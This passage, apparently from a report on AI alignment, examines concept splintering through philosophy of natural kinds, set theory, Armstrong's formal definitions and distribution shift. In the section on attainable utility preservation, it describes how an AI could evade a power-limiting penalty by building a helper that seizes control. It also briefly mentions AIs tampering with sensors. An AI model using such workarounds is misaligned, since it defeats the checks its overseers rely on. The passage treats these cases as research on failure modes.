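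Not every concept has a causal mechanism worth studying. Boyd himself thought that the definition of "fish fork" was largely arbitrary, and that being legally married in New York State depended partly on consent, which is psychological, and partly on conventions such as who counts as clergy. Some scientific kinds also don't seem to be clusters. Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, gives the example of electrons, which all have precisely the same mass, whereas tigers only usually have stripes.

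### Gold, water and hidden natures

The most serious objection to the cluster view comes from Saul Kripke, an American logician, and from Putnam's later work. They argued that people use features to find the things a word applies to, but that the nature of those things determines whether the word applies. Kripke pointed out that fool's gold looks like gold but isn't. He also thought that if a trick of the light had fooled everyone and gold turned out not to be yellow, it would still be gold. He concluded that a cluster of properties doesn't fix what such words refer to, even loosely.

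Putnam argued for the same conclusion with his Twin Earth thought experiment, in which another planet's lakes hold a liquid that only looks like water. He set part of the story in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could then have had exactly the same beliefs about "water", but Putnam held that they were talking about different liquids. People on Earth used the word to mean the same liquid as the stuff in their own lakes, whatever that turned out to be.

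It may seem odd to correct people in 1750 using chemistry they had never heard of. Putnam answered with a story about Archimedes and a piece of metal that no ancient test could distinguish from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold. But suppose that somebody melted it in front of him and it separated into two metals. Putnam thought that he would begin to doubt it was gold, and that after hearing how its structure differed from that of other gold he would agree that it wasn't. If so, nobody is imposing a modern definition on him, because he had intended the word to follow the hidden structure all along. (According to legend, Archimedes had once caught a goldsmith mixing silver into a crown, so he was a good man to ask.)

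Putnam also observed that most people rely on experts for this. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of one was the same as his idea of the other. But when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other English speakers could tell the difference.

If all words work this way, concepts are much less indeterminate than Armstrong supposes. When surface features separated, there would always be a right answer to discover, and every splintered concept would be a case of proxy failure. Engineers would need to find the nature behind the features and give it to the AI.

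But not all words work like this, as Putnam accepted. He wrote that some diseases, like tuberculosis, have turned out to have a common cause, while others are only groups of symptoms. If the liquid in Earth's lakes had been a mixture of unrelated substances, anything with enough of the surface features would have been water.

Many of the concepts that matter for an AI's goals look more like those groups of symptoms. It is hard to imagine scientists discovering what fairness is made of. Happiness is a better candidate because there is a feeling behind the smiles and survey answers, and Armstrong thinks we should go by the feeling if they separate. Boyd first presented his account of clusters in a 1988 defence of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and he argued that human goods such as health and friendship tend to support one another. If he is right, a mechanism holds goodness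 together too, and moral knowledge includes knowing when that mechanism will fail. The idea is attractive, but nobody has worked it out in nearly as much detail as biologists have for species.

The other difficulty is that a thing can have more than one nature. For Putnam, two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and he conceded that "importance is an interest-relative notion". Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. Its ice sinks in ordinary water, and animals that drink too much of it die. A chemist would call it a kind of water, but someone filling a fish tank has good reason to count it as a different liquid. People in 1750 intended "water" to name whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in the lakes, but that intention doesn't settle whether the extra neutron makes heavy water a different liquid.

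*Externalism without Essentialism* uses this concession to argue that Putnam can't support his own verdict on Twin Earth without Kripke's belief in essences, which Putnam later disowned. Hacking (2007) also thought that philosophers had conflated the two men's views, and that the more elaborate claims came from Kripke.

The word "jade" covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which have quite different chemical compositions. Putnam used it to show that a word can cover two hidden structures if both are common. But the philosopher Joseph LaPorte has pointed out that the Chinese carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite arrived from Burma in quantity in the eighteenth century, and that they could tell it was a different stone. By Putnam's reasoning about water, jadeite shouldn't have counted as jade. People came to call it jade anyway, and it would be strange to say they were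 wrong.

So "all human concepts" is too strong. Gold and electrons are not just bundles of features, and Hampton, who retested the story of the bird that became an insect, also thinks that only some everyday concepts depend on similarity. Armstrong's earlier wording, that *most* descriptive labels are collections of correlated features, is easier to defend. The primer isn't entirely consistent about this either. Franklin and colleagues recommend building AI systems that understand the principles behind their tasks rather than rely on correlations from the training data. That advice only makes sense if something sometimes underlies the correlations, and Boyd's mechanisms are the best account of what it could be.

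### Is mathematics exempt?

In a footnote, Franklin and colleagues write that the only concepts that don't splinter are those people can formalise with numbers or other mathematics. Taken literally, this can't be right, because Newton's concept of mass splintered even though it was about as formal as a concept in physics could be.

A more careful version would exempt only pure mathematics. Waismann believed something like this. He thought that giving a triangle's three sides described it fully, leaving no room for doubt. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, asks what Waismann would have said about triangles on curved surfaces, where it is unclear what counts as a straight line. On a globe, the equator and two lines of longitude can enclose a figure with three right angles.

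"The same size" is a clearer case of a mathematical concept that split. One natural way to compare the sizes of two collections is to pair off their members, as a host does to check that every guest has a chair. The other is to check whether one collection contains everything in the other and more, which would make it larger. Euclid made the second test a basic principle, that the whole is greater than the part.

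For finite collections the two tests always agree. There are five even numbers among the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and however anyone pairs those five with the ten, five numbers will go without a partner. But now take all the whole numbers, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and pair each one with its double:

1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, 4 with 8, …

Doubling pairs each whole number with exactly one even number and leaves no even number out, so by the first test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. By the second test there are fewer, because the whole numbers include all the even numbers and the odd ones too. With finite collections, if one way of pairing leaves nothing over, every way does. Here the result depends on how the pairing is done, since pairing each even number with itself leaves all the odd numbers over, while doubling leaves nothing over.

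Galileo described this paradox in 1638, using square numbers instead of even ones. He concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" don't apply to infinite collections. In the 1870s the German mathematician Georg Cantor instead kept pairing as the test of size and gave up the principle that the whole is always greater than the part. This let him prove that some infinities are larger than others, because every pairing of the whole numbers with the points on a line leaves some points out. Mathematicians built much of modern set theory on his choice.

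The logician Kurt Gödel thought that Cantor had no real alternative. He argued that changing the things in a collection shouldn't change how many there are, as long as they stay distinct. If someone could turn each whole number into its double, the whole numbers would become the even numbers, so both collections must have the same number of members.

In 2009 the philosopher Paolo Mancosu asked whether Cantor's theory had been inevitable, and drew attention to a rival in which the whole is always greater than the part. To find a collection's size in this theory, called its *numerosity*, you count its members up to some stopping point and then imagine the stopping point going to infinity. Up to 100 there are 100 whole numbers and 50 even ones, so about half of the whole numbers are even. There are as many even numbers as odd ones up to 100, but up to 101 there is one more odd number. Whether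 the two collections are the same size therefore depends on whether the infinite stopping point is even, which someone has to stipulate. Accepting the theory also means rejecting Gödel's argument, because adding one to every whole number gives 2, 3, 4 and so on, which is one member short of the original collection.

Shapiro calls the rival theory consistent but less elegant than Cantor's, with some rather ad hoc choices. That seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer Cantor's theory as the more useful one. But the way people had compared flocks of sheep or rows of chairs did not favour either test.

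### Polyhedra and their monsters

Mathematicians had to make a similar decision about the word "polyhedron". In the 1750s Leonhard Euler noticed that for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces always seems to equal two. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher of mathematics, roughly retold the formula's history as a classroom argument. A teacher proves the formula, and the students produce solids for which it fails.

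| Solid | Corners | Edges | Faces | Corners − edges + faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Picture frame with mitred joints | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped dent in one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

Some of the students refuse to call these solids polyhedra, a move Lakatos named "monster-barring". The class quickly sees that defining a polyhedron as any solid for which the proof works would make the theorem empty. Others keep the theorem by limiting it to solids without dents or holes. Others accept the monsters as polyhedra and look for a more general formula. On Shapiro's reading of this history, Greek mathematicians had proved a good deal about polyhedra without a definition that ruled the picture frame in or out, so the word had open texture. Both restricting the theorem and generalising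 it led to good mathematics.

Shapiro distinguishes this from the paradox about infinity. Past usage implied no answer about the picture frame but two contradictory answers about the even numbers, so in both cases somebody had to choose.

### When a formula stays the same and stops working

A formal definition keeps its meaning through all this. "There is a pairing that leaves nothing over" applies to the same collections now as it would have in Galileo's time. But people began to question whether it still captured what they meant by "the same size".

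The theory of computation has the same gap. Since the 1930s mathematicians have had an exact definition of a computable function, roughly one that some step-by-step procedure could work out given unlimited time and memory. The Ackermann function meets this definition, but according to Shapiro, working out its value for the inputs 5 and 5 would take more particles than there are in the universe. The definition therefore doesn't help a programmer who wants to know whether a calculation will finish in practice.

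Armstrong and Gorman give an example from AI safety, a method called *attainable utility preservation*. Alexander Turner and colleagues designed it to stop an AI from gaining power or causing large side effects while it does its job. The AI has a list of extra goals that it isn't trying to achieve. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve each of them afterwards, and how well it could have done if it had done nothing. In its simplest form, the penalty for an action is the sum of the differences:

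penalty(a) = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(a) is how well the AI could achieve extra goal i after taking action a. The reasoning is that power is useful for almost anything. Suppose a warehouse robot could score 2 out of 10 on each of five extra goals, and seizing all the keys would raise each score to 9. The penalty would be 35, so the robot would leave the keys alone.

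In typical situations like this the penalty does track power, but Armstrong has argued that an AI could get around it by building a helper. Suppose the robot builds a second machine that seizes the keys and then obstructs the robot just enough to keep the robot's scores at 2. As long as building the helper adds little to the penalty, the total stays close to zero. The helper now controls the warehouse on the robot's behalf, even though every term in the formula means what it did before.

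Armstrong and Gorman describe this as the splintering of the concepts "power" and "side effect". They add that one could equally well say that the concepts stay the same and only their correlation with the formula breaks down. The second description seems better here, because the robot and its helper have plainly gained power. This is a proxy failure in which the proxy is a mathematical formula. The formula is already precise, so making it more precise wouldn't help. Its designers would have to find out where it stops agreeing with the informal idea of power, and they can't do that by studying the formula alone.

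## The formal definition of splintering

A formula can stay the same while the world stops matching it, so a definition of splintering has to compare an older description of the world, in which a concept works, with a newer one, in which it may not. Armstrong's 2020 essay does this with a small amount of mathematics, by restating an old goal in the terms of the new description. The goal has splintered if any two reasonable restatements disagree, and otherwise it has survived. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which restatements are reasonable.

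### What a model consists of

Armstrong writes the three parts of a model as M = (F, E, Q). F is the set of features, each with a set of possible values. E is the set of *environments*, the situations the model covers, written as combinations of feature values. Q is a probability distribution that represents the model's expectations by giving the chance that one thing is true given another.

Armstrong invented a toy gas small enough to write out in full. Its pressure P and volume V are whole numbers from 1 to 4, its temperature T is a whole number from 1 to 16, and its only law is PV = T. This allows 16 states, and Q gives each a probability of 1/16. If P = 2 and V = 3, T must be 6. Given only that T = 4, P is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4. T is never 7, because no two whole numbers up to 4 multiply to make 7.

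We can use the same toy gas to measure how strongly features depend on one another. In information theory, the *entropy* of a feature is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find its value. The entropy is 2 for pressure, 2 for volume and about 3.08 for temperature, which adds up to about 7.08. But the gas has only 16 equally likely states, so 4 questions are enough to find all three values. The difference, about 3.08 questions, is the amount of information the features share, and it would be zero if they were independent.

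If a conveyor belt carries equal numbers of perfectly typical bleggs and rubes, finding out an object's seven features would take seven yes-or-no questions if each feature were treated separately, but only one if they are treated together. The difference of six is a fair measure of how much the word "blegg" conveys, and it would fall to zero if the features became completely independent. However, Armstrong points out that listing temperature a second time under another name adds another 3.08 to the measure without adding any information about the gas.

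### Refining a model

A new model M\* = (F\*, E\*, Q\*) is a *refinement* of M if it covers everything M covered and predicts at least as well. Armstrong connects the two with a map, q, from new environments to old ones, which drops any detail that M doesn't include. Every old environment must have at least one new environment that maps to it, and often has several. M\* can also include environments with no counterpart in M, and q is undefined for those.

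To compare predictions, someone can put an old question to the new model. The chance of E₁ given E₂ in the old terms becomes

Q\*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q\*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new environments that map to E₁. M\* refines M if these answers are at least as good as the ones Q gave. "Good" can mean accurate, simple or some mixture, and Armstrong leaves the choice open.

His main example comes from physics. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas in moles and R is a constant. It treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation corrects it:

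(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a reflects how strongly the molecules attract one another, and b reflects how much room they take up. Both differ from gas to gas. (Armstrong mentions only b.) The map q drops a and b, so containers of helium and carbon dioxide with the same pressure, volume, temperature and number of moles are two environments in the new model but one in the old.

This hardly matters under ordinary conditions. For a mole of any gas in 24.9 litres at 27°C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1 bar, and the van der Waals equation gives a figure only 0.4% lower for carbon dioxide. In a one-litre tank at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives 24.9 bar for a mole of any gas, but the van der Waals equation gives about 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 bar for helium.

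### Restating a reward

A reward function gives each environment a number that an AI tries to make as large as possible. A *refactoring* of an old reward R is a new reward R\* that gives the same number in every case the old model covered:

R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

Suppose that the old model has only the features "red" and "smooth", that it covers only typical bleggs and rubes, and that R counts the red objects. A refined model adds "cube" and "dark" (meaning that the object doesn't glow). R\* could then count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, because on the old belt these are all the same objects. It could also be any weighted mixture of the four counts, as long as the weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's mixtures is

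R\* = cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red

This gives 1 for a rube and 0 for a blegg, as it should, even though it penalises redness.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Equal mixture | Armstrong's mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | ¾ | ½ |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | ¾ | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | ¼ | −1 |

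An AI with Armstrong's mixture would still do well in some new conditions. If it glimpsed only a patch of red, it could use Q to infer that the object was probably also a smooth, dark cube, and would treat it as a rube. But it would prefer a blue cube to a rube, and would want to get rid of red eggs.

### The preliminary definition and its failure

Armstrong's first attempt at a definition is that M\* splinters R if two refactorings of R disagree about something that has more than zero probability in M\*. This handles the easy cases. The new model can describe a blue cube, but if blue cubes never occur, the disagreements in the last three rows of the table don't count. More detail doesn't cause splintering by itself either, so dividing red into "red" and "reddish-purple" is harmless as long as the reddish-purple objects are otherwise normal rubes.

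Armstrong imagines a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one furry red cube. The number of red objects then differs from the number of smooth objects by one part in a billion, so by this definition the reward has splintered.

The reward splinters even if the extra object is an ordinary rube containing palladium. One refactoring counts every red object except this one. It matches R in all the old cases, since this object wasn't among them, but it disagrees with the plain count about the new object. Running the belt for a few more seconds splinters the reward in the same way. The preliminary definition is therefore met whenever anything new can happen, because someone can always take a refactoring and change its value in the new case alone.

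This is a version of a puzzle about induction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He made up the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours for emeralds first examined later.

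### Natural refactorings

Armstrong's repair is to count only *natural* refactorings, which have to meet three conditions:

- R\* approximately matches R in the old cases.
- R\* has a simple definition in terms of the new features and the old reward.
- The new features themselves have simple definitions.

M\* splinters R if R has no natural refactoring, or if it has several that differ by more than some tolerance. Refactorings that differ only on the furred cube fall within the tolerance, since it is one object in a billion. The simplicity condition rules out "every red object except that one", and the condition on features rules out reintroducing the exception as a feature.

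The gas laws illustrate the repaired definition. Suppose a customer pays a supplier by the amount of gas in a tank. Under the ideal gas law, n = PV/RT, so the contract can use either n or PV/RT. At ordinary pressure the two differ by less than half a percent. But for a mole of gas in a one-litre tank, PV/RT is only 0.90 moles for carbon dioxide and 1.02 for helium. With a tolerance of 1%, the reward has splintered, because both versions of the contract are simple and they now differ by more than that.

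The customer wanted gas, so there is little doubt about which version to keep. In this report's terms, paying by PV/RT is a proxy failure. The definition would give the same result if the customer had no idea what to prefer, so it doesn't distinguish proxy failure from indeterminacy. For Armstrong, whether the human's own reward has splintered along with the AI's is a further question.

He extends the definition from rewards to features. He tests a feature such as "dead" with a reward that gives one point whenever the feature applies. If the new model splinters that reward, it splinters the feature. A model splinters if any of its features does.

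A chain of natural refactorings can also hide a choice between two readings of the reward. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube, and the AI notices only colour, so it takes its reward to be for red objects. When it moves to a wider world, and later when it learns to see shape, the natural step each time is to keep counting red objects. But if it goes back to the training data with both features in view, it finds that the original reward could just as well have been for cubes. Armstrong concludes that an AI should always check for splintering against the model of its original training environment, not against the latest refactoring of that model.

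### What counts as simple

Armstrong admits that the repaired definition contains "caveats and weaselly terms". It uses "simply" twice, and he doesn't define the word. He suggests *algorithmic simplicity*, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that does the job. But this length depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the program, and that amount can easily be larger than the difference between "red" and "red except for that one".

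Goodman had seen the same problem. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (grue with the colours swapped) would need a date to define "green", and would think green was the complicated one. In Armstrong's more practical example, it matters a lot whether a new feature is temperature or distance from a standard temperature. "Warmer is better" is simple to express in terms of temperature, but an AI that records only the distance from 20°C can't express it at all, because it can't tell 15°C from 25°C.

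Exceptions are sometimes right, too. A reader of Armstrong's essay imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The manager wants the machine to sort every rube except the one on display. An AI with the feature "in the display case" could state this exception simply, but without that feature the exception looks as arbitrary as grue.

Daniel Filan pressed Armstrong on this in the AXRP interview. The blockchain, which records Bitcoin transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. Filan wants a high bank balance. An AI could infer that he will keep wanting one, or that he wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Everything he has done so far fits both interpretations. A cautious compromise between them doesn't help, because averaging a desire for a high balance with a desire for a low one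 leaves no preference about the balance.

Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly in this sense, but argued that few of the possible extensions are worth considering. If Filan's wishes were going to reverse, his behaviour would probably show some sign of it. None of our other values work like that, and most people would say they didn't want theirs to. Armstrong also thought that strange extensions would tend to cancel out, since for every one in which a value reverses there is another in which it grows. This can work: if one extension multiplies a value by −1 and an equally likely one multiplies it by 3, the average is the original value. But someone has to decide that the two are equally likely, and Filan suggested that this amounts to having a *prior*, a set of starting probabilities for different concepts.

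Armstrong's general defence was that this is just the ordinary problem of induction. That's reasonable, since scientists get by without a solution to grue, and nobody should expect more from a theory of goals. But values are harder in one respect. After Goodman's date, a jeweller can look at a new emerald and see that it is green. An AI that has wrongly reversed a goal won't discover the mistake by looking at the world, because the mistake isn't about the world. It would have to learn of the mistake from people and treat what they said as a reason to change.

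### Features that never varied

Simplicity doesn't help with features that were the same throughout training. Suppose engineers train an AI on examples of happy and sad people. All of them are human, so the data give it no reason to keep people human, and it could end up replacing them with cheerful-looking robots.

Armstrong's proposed fix is to penalise unfamiliar worlds. He takes the logarithm of an environment's probability in the training model, log Q(e), which is close to zero for common environments and very negative for rare ones. His first formula for combining this with the reward is

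(max R − R(e)) × log Q(e)

where max R is the highest reward in training. As written, this seems to have a mistake in it. If the robots score the maximum reward, the first factor is zero and the penalty disappears, however strange their world is. A weighted sum, R(e) + α log Q(e), would keep the penalty in place.

Armstrong thinks the approach is too strict without exceptions. Time is also a feature, so every moment after training would count as unfamiliar. He suggests that designers list the features that may change, but warns that each feature added to the list creates new ways to go wrong.

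### Measuring how far a reward has splintered

In 2021 Armstrong proposed a number to go with the definition. His example is an AI that talks to people, who then click either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". The AI gets a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Later it learns to recognise smiles and finds that in training almost everyone who clicked "happy" had also smiled, so the reward could have been for the click or for the smile.

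That makes little difference while clicks and smiles are correlated, since an AI that gets more of one gets more of the other. The reward itself splinters only when the correlation breaks down, for instance when smiling people leave before they reach the survey or bored people click at random.

The AI considers many candidate rewards, r, and gives each one a weight:

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

Here d(r, R) is how far the candidate departs from the original reward R on the training data, and c(r) is the candidate's complexity. A candidate that fits the data perfectly and has a complexity of 0.69 gets a weight of ½. Grue-like exceptions lower a candidate's weight because they add complexity. Picking out one object among a billion adds about 21 (the natural logarithm of a billion), which divides the weight by a billion.

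Next, m(r) is the highest expected value of r that the AI could reach with any *policy*, meaning any rule for choosing its actions. The measure of splintering is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The sum on the left gives each candidate the policy that suits it best. The term on the right is the most the AI can get from the weighted mixture of candidates when it has to settle on one policy. Suppose there are two candidates, clicks and smiles, each with a weight of ½, and three policies:

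| Policy | Clicked happy | Smiled | Equal mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solve the person's problem, then offer the survey | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nag until the person clicks | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tell jokes and forget the survey | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Each candidate can reach 1.0 with its own best policy, so the left-hand sum is ½ × 1.0 + ½ × 1.0 = 1.0. Solving the person's problem gives the mixture its best score, 0.8, so the measure is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. If solving the problem were the only policy available, both terms would be 0.8 and the measure would be 0.

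The measure can never be negative. Take whichever policy is best for the mixture. Its score there is the weighted sum of its scores on the candidates, and on each candidate it can do no better than that candidate's own best policy. The term on the right therefore can't exceed the one on the left. (Armstrong calls the measure "always positive", but it is zero whenever one policy is best for every candidate.)

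This score measures how much the ambiguity matters to a particular agent. An AI that can only solve people's problems scores 0. It scores 0.1 if it learns to nag and 0.2 if it also learns to joke, even though the training data and the two candidates stay the same. This fits the idea that an agent's own actions can break the correlation between features. A low score for a weak AI is therefore poor evidence that its designers stated the goal well.

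The measure is also sensitive to scale. Suppose nobody smiled more than once in training, so that "number of smiles" fits the data as well as "smiled". If the jokes produce ten smiles per conversation, telling jokes gives the mixture its best score, 5.1. The measure rises only to 0.4, even though the AI now ignores the survey almost completely. Armstrong would have the AI ask for advice or act more cautiously once the measure passed a threshold, but he doesn't say how to set one. Finding the best policy for every candidate could also take an enormous amount of computation.

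Learning more can sometimes repair a splintered reward. Armstrong describes an AI that is both a social worker and a police officer, rewarded for making people happy in some training cases and for enforcing the law in others. When it meets a case in which the two conflict, the training data don't determine what it should do. It might then discover that its programmers approve of both, and use their approval as a more general goal that covers the conflict. That would reunify the reward, although "whatever the programmers approve of" is also a concept that could splinter.

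### Does the model have to change?

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, objected that Armstrong had combined two different problems. He described a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. All the cats in its training pictures are black and all the dogs are white, so it learns to classify them by colour. It then fails on pictures of white cats and black dogs.

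The classifier's model has not changed. Its features are the pixels, which could represent a white cat from the start, and Q already covered every possible picture. Holtman pointed out that this is true of most machine learning systems, because their designers fix the set of features and training changes only the probabilities. He suggested that a system splinters when it revises its own model, not when it merely meets unfamiliar cases. Alternatively, both unfamiliar cases and model revision might cause splintering.

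Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one might work for the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. Engineers can guard against unfamiliar cases by controlling the surroundings or by having the system watch for changes in them, but they have to change the learning system to guard against bad revisions. He agreed that the options once something has gone wrong, such as switching the system off, are much the same. Armstrong said he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself without anyone switching it off.

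One refinement in Armstrong's technical notes from August 2020 is *environment extension*, in which the features stay the same and only the range of environments grows, as when a system moves from training to wider use. "Label black animals as cats" and "label cat-shaped animals as cats" are then two natural refactorings that label white cats differently. So the definition covers Holtman's cat example, but only because an engineer can write down the larger model. The classifier never does, and a system can't use the definition to detect a change it doesn't represent. Holtman's objection is therefore a serious one for Armstrong's plan to have agents notice splintering themselves, but not for the definition.

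Holtman also recommended avoiding the problem by defining rewards only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, and ensuring that no revision of the model changes those features. This would keep the reward stable, but it replaces splintering with proxy failure, since the AI that tampers with its carbon dioxide sensors has exactly this kind of reward.

Rohin Shah took a more favourable view in issue 115 of the Alignment Newsletter (*AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework*), a digest of AI safety research that he edited. He summarised Armstrong's essay as a more formal way to study what happens when a system leaves its training distribution. Researchers usually say only that a system has left it, whereas Armstrong looks at which model the system had before and which one it moves to. Shah wrote only that this "could be a fruitful approach" for people who wanted more formality.

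Shah's summary also blurs the distinction between splintering and refinement. He describes splintering as one environment in a coarse model becoming many in a finer one, as when "a litre of gas" becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen. By Armstrong's definitions that is only refinement, and a reward for filling balloons might still work in the finer model.

### The version in category theory

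Armstrong later rebuilt the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. The objects here are models, and the maps, called *morphisms*, link possible worlds in one model to possible worlds in another. In *Generalised models as a category*, he wrote that he was "not fully sold" on category theory, but that fitting his ideas to it made him think carefully.

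Two models match perfectly if they could both be partial views of one underlying reality. Newton's physics and relativity don't, because they make different predictions. For imperfect matches like this, Armstrong added a distance, defined as the smallest total change to the two probability distributions that would make them consistent. For example, if the share of red objects is 50% in one model and 60% in another, the distance is 0.2, because the probabilities of "red" and "not red" must each change by 0.1. The distance measures how much two models differ on the facts, but it doesn't include rewards.

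In *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), a category theorist found that Armstrong had not settled which maps to allow. The links between worlds only record whether two worlds correspond, but the models are probabilistic, so the links don't determine how likely each combination of worlds is. Even the most basic way of learning, finding out one fact and discarding the worlds that contradict it, fails all of Armstrong's consistency conditions unless the map is read backwards.

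The critic suggested replacing the links with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models, but still thought the project was worth pursuing. Very little category theory applies without the right maps. Finding them might let mathematicians prove that a procedure for updating a model is safe, or that no procedure of a certain kind is safe.

Armstrong similarly admitted to AXRP in September 2022 that the formalism might be too general, since it is easy to construct toy examples in which extending a concept succeeds and others in which it fails. He had built it mainly to reassure himself that one framework could express any change of model, however strange. He didn't know whether it was useful for anything except thinking, and he expected to find out from experiments.

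### Why study transitions at all

Theoretical work on AI usually describes an ideal reasoner and then tries to approximate it. The best-known ideal is AIXI, a mathematical agent from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. Armstrong was reacting to this approach when he called for studying the step from one imperfect model to another.

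His best argument is that an ideal reasoner can fail to notice when its goal might no longer make sense. If AIXI moved from classical to quantum physics, it would shift weight from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics. It makes the same kind of shift after every observation, so nothing in the calculation marks this one as a possible problem for its goal, but comparing the old and new models could.

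He also argues that ethics has no ideal to approximate, because nobody has a complete moral theory to program. People start from rules of thumb and extend them, and they can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection would be. Many tasks need only a few extensions. A sorting robot, for example, has to handle the odd eggs that reach it, but doesn't need a theory of every possible egg.

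Armstrong accepts that anyone can redescribe a transition afterwards as ordinary learning, by choosing an ideal broad enough to include the new feature from the beginning. He argues, however, that the hard part was the missing feature, which nobody knew to include. That is fair, but his definition doesn't find missing features either. It takes the new model as given and covers only what happens to the old reward.

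He still relies partly on the ideal. He uses simplicity to decide which refactorings are natural, and if simplicity means the length of a computer program, AIXI weighs its hypotheses by the same standard. Looking at transitions gives an AI a good reason to stop and check its goal at a particular moment, but the AI still needs another basis for choosing between "red" and "cube".

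## Distribution shift and what training data leave undecided

If every red object in the training data is a cube, nothing in the data favours "red" over "cube". Researchers in statistics and machine learning have studied this problem under other names for decades and can now prove a good deal about when it is solvable.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the features of a case and y for its label. Researchers classify a shift by which probability changes:

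- *Covariate shift*: P(x) changes, but P(y | x), the chance of each label given the features, stays the same. A hospital admits older patients, but any particular patient would get the same diagnosis as before.
- *Label shift*: P(y) changes, but P(x | y) stays the same. Flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms don't change.
- *Concept shift*: P(y | x) changes. Pluto had the same features in 2007 as in 2005, but astronomers no longer called it a planet.

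These kinds of shift overlap. Suppose that 90% of people with flu have a cough and 20% of other people do. If the share of people with flu rises from 1% to 10%, the chance that somebody with a cough has flu rises from about 4% to 33%, so this label shift changes P(y | x) too. Measuring concept shift is also hard because it requires labels from after the shift. According to *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), earlier theory offered no rigorous way to measure it on real data.

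Splintering usually starts with a change in P(x), when combinations of features appear that were missing or very rare before. In a proxy failure, the new cases already have settled labels, as Holtman's white cats were already known to be cats. But death went through a covariate shift into cases without settled labels, because P(dead | x) had no agreed value for the first patients on ventilators whose brains had failed. A concept shift followed when legislatures supplied a value, and a patient who would have been alive under the old legal definition became legally dead with the same features.

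### Two features that separate

Suppose objects on Yudkowsky's conveyor belt can be blue (feature A) and egg-shaped (feature B), and half of all objects have each feature. In training, the two features always occur together, so every object is either a blue egg labeled "blegg" or a red cube labeled "rube". In deployment, the features are independent.

| Object | Share in training | Share in deployment | Label if the factory meant A | Label if it meant B |
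| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue egg | 50% | 25% | Blegg | Blegg |
| Red cube | 50% | 25% | Rube | Rube |
| Blue cube | 0% | 25% | Blegg | Rube |
| Red egg | 0% | 25% | Rube | Blegg |

Before and after the shift, half the objects are blue and half are eggs, so a monitor that tracks each feature separately would show no change. Counting the objects in each bin wouldn't reveal the shift either, because a machine that sorts by A and one that sorts by B both still put half of them in the blegg bin. But if A is the intended rule and the machine learned B, it now missorts every blue cube and red egg. These make up half of all the objects, so the machine does no better than chance.

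A monitor that checks whether A and B agree would detect the shift almost at once, because the chance that ten deployment objects in a row all have matching features is 1 in 1,024. But checking pairs can miss other shifts. Suppose A and B are independent from the start, and a third feature is present exactly when they differ. Any two of the three features look independent, so if the third stops following this rule and becomes random, the relationship within each pair stays the same. Seven features have 21 pairs and 35 triples, and a system with hundreds of features has far too many combinations for anyone to monitor.

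### Underspecification

Engineers normally test a system on labelled cases kept out of training. If those cases come from the same belt as the training cases, sorting by A and sorting by B both score 100%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* when it could return many different rules that do equally well on such a test. Which rule it returns can then depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training started from.

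Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day, so early case counts determine only that difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two forecasts start out the same, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first and less than 5% in the second.

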